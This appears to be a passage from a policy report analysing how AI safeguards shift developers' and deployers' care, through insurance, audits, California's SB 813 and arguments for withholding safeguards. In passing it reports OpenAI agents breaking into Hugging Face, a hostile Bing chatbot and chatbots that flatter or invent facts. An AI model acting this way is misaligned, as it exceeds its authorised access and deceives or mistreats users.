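An insurer that cannot see a company's precautions has to influence them through the price and extent of cover. *AI Liability Insurance With an Example in AI-Powered E-diagnosis System* (Ge and Zhu, 2023) models an insurer that observes a company's losses but not its effort. The company can reduce part of the loss by collecting more training data, but the rest comes from the system's unpredictability and stays the same whatever the company does. The insurer sets a premium and the share of the loss it will cover, knowing that the company will then choose the effort that suits it best. Because the insurer sees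 only the total loss, any cover it offers against bad luck also covers carelessness.

The number of people affected makes this worse. Ge and Zhu cite CT scan reading times of 0.744 minutes for an AI system and 3.623 minutes for a doctor, so one faulty system can misdiagnose about five times as many patients as one faulty doctor in the same period.

The memo warns that conditions may also lead companies to put their effort into controls that are easy to display and neglect those that reduce accidents. If a small breach cancels a toymaker's whole liability cover, an injured child's family may find nobody able to compensate them. The memo therefore prefers a surcharge or a larger uncovered share of the loss for minor breaches, with time to correct them, and would refuse payment only for serious ones. Conditions on care also don't limit how much of the risky activity companies undertake.

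### Inspection and minimum duties

Moral hazard depends on hidden conduct. A developer or insurer can remove that by inspecting a deployer's tests, and can then reward testing directly. But inspection is expensive, and the inspector often needs the inspected company's help. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. It used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models and relied on a model from the same family as the attackers, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. Inspecting a toymaker would cost far less, but the inspection would go out of date as soon as the developer changed the model inside the bear.

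Minimum legal duties apply even to companies that no insurer or developer inspects, though regulators would struggle to enforce them on thousands of small deployers. These duties need to cover both developers and deployers, because in the model by Laufer and colleagues, a weak minimum for the deployer alone leads the developer to do less for safety.

### Telling deployers what a safeguard misses

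In the earlier example, telling the overconfident toymaker what its filter really stops would cut its accident rate from 6.6 to 1 per cent. This costs almost nothing and removes no one's protection.

Whether people act on such information is less certain. In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) gave 45 frequent chatbot users a browser tool that flagged worrying answers, such as invented facts or flattery, during two weeks of ordinary use. Nearly all the users said they had become more aware of possible harms, but this did not necessarily lead to a visible change in behaviour. A company with a product to protect may respond more than someone chatting at home. It would also help to name the testing that remains, such as an hour-long conversation about matches and medicines, because a testing team can't act on a general warning.

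Telling deployers what a safeguard does corrects only mistaken beliefs. A toymaker that knows exactly what a filter stops may still cut its own tests, and publishing the filter's gaps may also help people who want to misuse the product.

### A credible threat to withdraw access

Suppose the toymaker has a 90 per cent filter, and the developer responds to any accident by cutting off the toymaker's access, which costs the toymaker another 100 in lost business. The toymaker's care rises from 2.3 units to 3.0, and its accident rate falls from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. To restore all the care that the filter displaced, the developer would have to threaten a loss of 900, which is more than most toymakers are worth.

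The threat also has to be believable, which is harder with a customer whose product has millions of users. Leaving the response unclear, as the United States does over Taiwan, might make a large customer cautious, but it would also deter honest customers from reporting their own failures. Smaller penalties are easier to carry out, so a developer could first raise the price, then withhold new features, and suspend the customer only if nothing changed.

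A suspended customer can open another account, as FoloToy may have done. It can also rent another company's model or download one, and end up with weaker safeguards than before.

### Liability insurance for AI companies

An insurer can combine several of these remedies and, unlike a developer acting alone, can make a poor company take large losses seriously. If the toymaker with capital of 10 must insure the full loss of 100, and the insurer inspects its tests and sets an accurate premium based on them, the toymaker's accident rate falls from 10 per cent to 1 per cent.

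The policy raises the toymaker's expected cost from 3.3 to 5.6, so the toymaker won't buy it unless the law or the developer requires it. If the insurer doesn't check what its customers do, full cover removes their reason to take care, so compulsory insurance can make things worse than no insurance. The memo reaches a similar conclusion for thinly capitalised AI companies, provided that insurers share costs, price by risk and monitor.

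Insurance also affects who gets sued. Injured people and their lawyers prefer defendants who can pay, so when small deployers have no money, claims tend to go to the developer. If every toymaker had to carry insurance, families would have less reason to sue the developer, and the developer might then take less care.

A shared model also creates losses that insurers can't easily spread. Insurers can normally pay for one factory's fire because the other factories didn't burn, but a faulty update to a popular model could cause harm in thousands of products at once. The memo compares this to the faulty CrowdStrike security update that disabled about 8.5 million Windows devices in July 2024. It proposes a public fund for losses on that scale, limited to companies that meet basic safety conditions. The fund would have the same weakness as a bank rescue, because companies that expect help in a common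 disaster have less reason to avoid depending on the same model.

### Legal protection for companies that pass a check

A state can also reward care by protecting companies that pass an outside inspection. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes a strong version of this in the first draft of California's SB 813. The attorney general would have approved private bodies to certify AI models and applications. If a certified product injured someone, certification would have been an affirmative defence, defeating the claim except in cases of intentional misconduct.

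The committee's analysis objected that a company with immunity has less reason to be careful and that victims would bear the losses. It also noted that Fathom, the group sponsoring the bill, hoped to become one of the certifiers, and that applicants would audit their own independence. Both the California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California opposed the bill.

Whether such a defence makes companies careless depends on the certifier's standard. Suppose 60 of the toymaker's 100 in accident costs comes from lawsuits and 40 from lost sales. Once certified, it owes an injured child's family nothing and has only 40 to lose, so it would take 3.7 units of care and have an accident rate of 2.5 per cent. If the certifier demands 5 units, the toymaker complies because that is cheaper than facing lawsuits, and the rate falls to 0.7 per cent. If the certifier demands more than about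 5.4 units, the toymaker would rather go without the certificate. (This ignores the certifier's fee.) Certification can therefore make products safer than lawsuits do if the standard is strict, but it makes them more dangerous if the standard is lax.

The legislature then weakened the protection. A later draft, shown in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have made courts presume that the developer of a certified product had taken reasonable care, unless the claimant proved otherwise. Lawmakers dropped that presumption too. The version that Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), says only that an audit done to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm.

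Under the law, a state agency will designate "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. These organizations may charge the companies they assess, but the fee must not depend on the result. No company has to hire one. A companion law, AB 1405, requires auditors who check compliance with state AI law to register, and bars them from assessing their own earlier work. The auditors' reports must describe the limits of the audit and how the company should fix any faults.

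Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) suggests that courts may count an audit in the company's favour, but notes that the phrase is unclear. An audit could also count against a company that read about a fault and didn't repair it, so the final law is less likely than the first draft to weaken care. If an audit reduced the toymaker's expected lawsuit costs by a fifth, from 60 to 48, its accident rate would rise only from 1 to 1.1 per cent.

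Supporters see outside audits mainly as a check on companies' claims about themselves. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said the state can't expect industry to "grade its own homework" (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) noted that most AI systems are trade secrets that outsiders can't examine. It also cited Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who called in June 2026 for mandatory third-party testing of the most powerful models. OpenAI supported both bills.

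The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed California's AI auditing laws because the state would set its own rules while national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). A voluntary system also has a selection problem, since companies that already take care are the most likely to pay for an audit.

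These predictions can't be tested yet. On 18 September Newsom ordered the agency to publish its criteria for the verification organisations by May 2027 rather than the original deadline of January 2028. He also asked for advice on placing inspectors inside the leading AI companies. Because California has a moratorium on chatbot toys, the first deployers to use the audits there will have to be in other businesses.

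### The doomed climber

These remedies all assume that the developer should supply the safeguard. In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) present an argument that sometimes it shouldn't, as a puzzle for those who disagree. They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would only help her climb higher before she falls, so it would be wrong to give it to her.

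Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure will certainly happen. They define a failure as an event that directly causes at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is expected to be when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at the time of that first failure.
4. Nobody should do something that they expect to make things worse.

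It follows that nobody should provide the safety measures, though Cappelen and colleagues exempt most ordinary precautions because aircraft maintenance checklists, for example, don't obviously make aircraft more dangerous over time.

Cappelen and colleagues consider three kinds of reply. Optimists reject the first premise and expect safety to improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that safety always depends on fallible people and devices, and that it requires precision while damage does not. They compare this to a dartboard, whose center gets much harder to hit as it shrinks. Even if AI helped build the protections, chance fluctuations could at some point put danger ahead.

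Others would make failures less severe, for instance by limiting the damage a failing system can do. Cappelen and colleagues respond that this requires the same unattainable precision, and that it may also delay failure until the system is more powerful. They concede that some measures both prevent failures and make them less severe, like handles on the rock face the climber can grab as she falls. Such measures might be worth providing even if she climbs higher.

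The remaining replies are that people may learn from the first failure, that AI may do enough good to outweigh it, and that preventing small disasters may be worthwhile even if a large one is coming. Cappelen and colleagues illustrate the last reply with a terrorist who plans to destroy a village, then a town, then a city. Saving the village is clearly right, even though it makes the first attack larger. They accept the example but doubt that it resembles AI, because nobody can be sure that later AI disasters are inevitable.

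That answer also weakens their first premise. If people can't be sure of a final catastrophe, they probably can't be sure of a failure that kills 10,000 either, and the conclusion depends heavily on that certainty. Suppose a failure in the first year would cause 1 unit of damage, and the damage a failure would cause grows by 20 per cent a year. The table gives the expected damage from the first failure if this growth never stops, and if it stops after ten years because people stop building more powerful systems or learn to make them reliable.

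| Chance of failure each year | Expected damage, endless climb | Expected damage, ten-year climb |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.25 | 1.2 |
| 25% | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| 10% | No limit | 1.4 |
| 5% | No limit | 1.0 |
| 2% | No limit | 0.5 |

(The figures are invented to show the effect.)

Cappelen and colleagues are right that better safety always makes the first failure worse if the climb never ends. But if it lasts ten years, a small improvement in safety does harm and a large one does good. So the disagreement is about whether the climb ends, which nobody knows.

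Their argument also holds only if the early fall stops the climber, or at least slows her down. If she gets up bruised and starts again, withholding the chalk leads to many small falls and perhaps the large one as well. Early failures sometimes change behaviour. Kumma's helped bring about new laws, but Alilo's toy bunny failed the same tests two years in a row.

The argument fits deployers poorly, because a toy bear does not become more powerful each year it avoids a scandal, although its maker may sell more bears. The argument better fits the lab in Trammell's model, which responds to safety work by building a more capable system.

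### The dangerous valley

*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes a related problem that can arise even when disaster isn't certain. A developer receives much of the profit from releasing an AI system but bears only part of the damage if it goes wrong, so it will release some systems that are worth the risk to itself but not to society. It won't release a very unsafe system, because even the developer would lose by doing so. Safety work that makes such a system somewhat safer, but not safe enough to be worth the risk to society, can lead the developer to release it. The paper calls this middle range of safety the "dangerous valley".

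The same can happen to the toymaker. Suppose a new bear would bring it a profit of 20, and an accident would cost it 100 and everyone together 1,000. It launches if the chance of an accident is below 20 per cent, but society gains only if the chance is below 2 per cent. If a filter cuts the chance from 30 to 10 per cent, the toymaker launches a bear it would otherwise have held back, with an expected harm of 100 and a profit of 20. If the filter cuts the chance to 1 per cent, the expected harm is 10 and the launch is worthwhile.

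Guest and colleagues don't conclude that anyone should withhold safety work. They propose protecting models from theft by reckless companies and licensing risky systems so that a regulator could block releases that benefit only the developer. Further improving the safeguard also gets society out of the valley, though people may be harmed in the meantime.

The valley exists only for products that companies are holding back for fear of an accident. A toymaker with capital of 10 would launch this bear even with a 30 per cent chance of an accident, since it stands to gain 20 and can't lose more than 10. For that toymaker, any improvement in the filter makes children safer. Kumma was on sale with very little protection, so a better filter would probably have helped there too. The worry applies most to companies that have a lot to lose and have refused to launch something because they don't trust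 the model.

Guest and colleagues also give an example in which a missing safeguard may have done some good. In 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot, known as Bing or Sydney, that was visibly hostile to users, apparently because the company had not used existing training methods well. The episode made more people aware of the problem and did little harm. If Microsoft had fixed the chatbot quietly, people might have felt reassured about future systems, for which the same methods may not be enough. The example supports publicising failures more than it supports leaving faults in place, since researchers can demonstrate a fault in a test without exposing the public to it.

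### When would withholding be better?

Let *H* be the harm without the safeguard, *B* the reduction it would bring if nobody changed their behaviour, and *θ* the offset. With the safeguard, the harm is

*H* − (1 − *θ*)·*B*

Harm with the safeguard exceeds *H*, the harm without it, only if *θ* is above 1, meaning an offset of more than 100 per cent. If a filter would cut harmful conversations from 100 a month to 40 with deployers' care unchanged, an offset of 90 per cent leaves 94, still fewer than without the filter. An offset of 110 per cent leaves 106, and the developer would have done better not to provide the filter.

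Withholding the filter reduces total harm only if the offset is above 100 per cent, and even then it may not be the best choice. Some of the extra harm may come from more children enjoying the bear, and their enjoyment is a benefit. The developer could also supply the filter together with one of the remedies above. If a condition or a threat of suspension brought the offset down from 110 to 60 per cent, there would be 76 harmful conversations, fewer than if the developer withheld the filter.

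Withholding a safeguard can also be right even when the safeguard would reduce total harm, if it would shift harm onto people less able to bear it. Suppose a filter saves the toymaker 5 in expected losses, but the toymaker then makes the bear bolder, which causes 2 of extra, uncompensated harm to children. Total harm falls by 3. Anyone who thinks harm to a child matters more than two and a half times as much as the same loss to a company would still reject the filter. The developer might do better to make the toymaker compensate the children, but if it can't, withholding the filter is defensible.

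A developer rarely knows the offset in advance, so the argument for withholding safeguards is easy to misuse. In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), the economist Albert Hirschman examined two centuries of opposition to reform, from the French Revolution to the welfare state, and found that opponents repeatedly claimed a reform would produce the opposite of what it intended. The claim is attractive because it lets someone reject a reform while sharing its goal. Hirschman accepted that perverse effects happen but thought people claim them far more often than they occur.

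Peltzman's finding that car safety rules had saved nobody shows why that warning matters, since most later researchers found much smaller offsets. A developer that finds filters expensive could make a similar claim about its customers' carelessness. But Hirschman's point is about how people argue, so it can't show that the offset is small in any particular case. Dell'Acqua's recruiters, for instance, did judge candidates less accurately with the better AI. Someone who wants to withhold a safeguard should therefore have to estimate its offset for the deployers concerned, and explain why none of the cheaper remedies would bring that offset below 100 per cent.
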